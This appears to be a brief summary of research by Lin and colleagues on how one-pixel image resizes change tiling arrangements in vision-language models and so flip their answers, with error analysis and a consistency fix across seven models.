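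Seven models were tested on four sets of questions, using pairs of images that differed by one pixel in height or width. The difference changed the arrangement in some pairs but not in nearby control pairs. Answers switched between correct and incorrect 5.59 percentage points more often, on average, when the arrangement changed.

Resizing also alters the pixels, so Lin and colleagues separated the two effects in four of the models. Changing only the arrangement switched more answers than changing only the image, by 3.6 to 7.9 points. Abrupt changes in preprocessing can therefore cause errors beyond those caused by a network's response to object size.

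Lin and colleagues examined 300 errors that they could correct by changing only the arrangement. In 59.3% of them, the model could still transcribe the relevant text from the same tokens when told what to read, so the necessary detail had often survived. Using the same arrangement for both images in a pair made answers more consistent in all four models. In three of them, the arrangement with more tokens or tiles also improved accuracy, but in Qwen3-VL either arrangement lowered it slightly.
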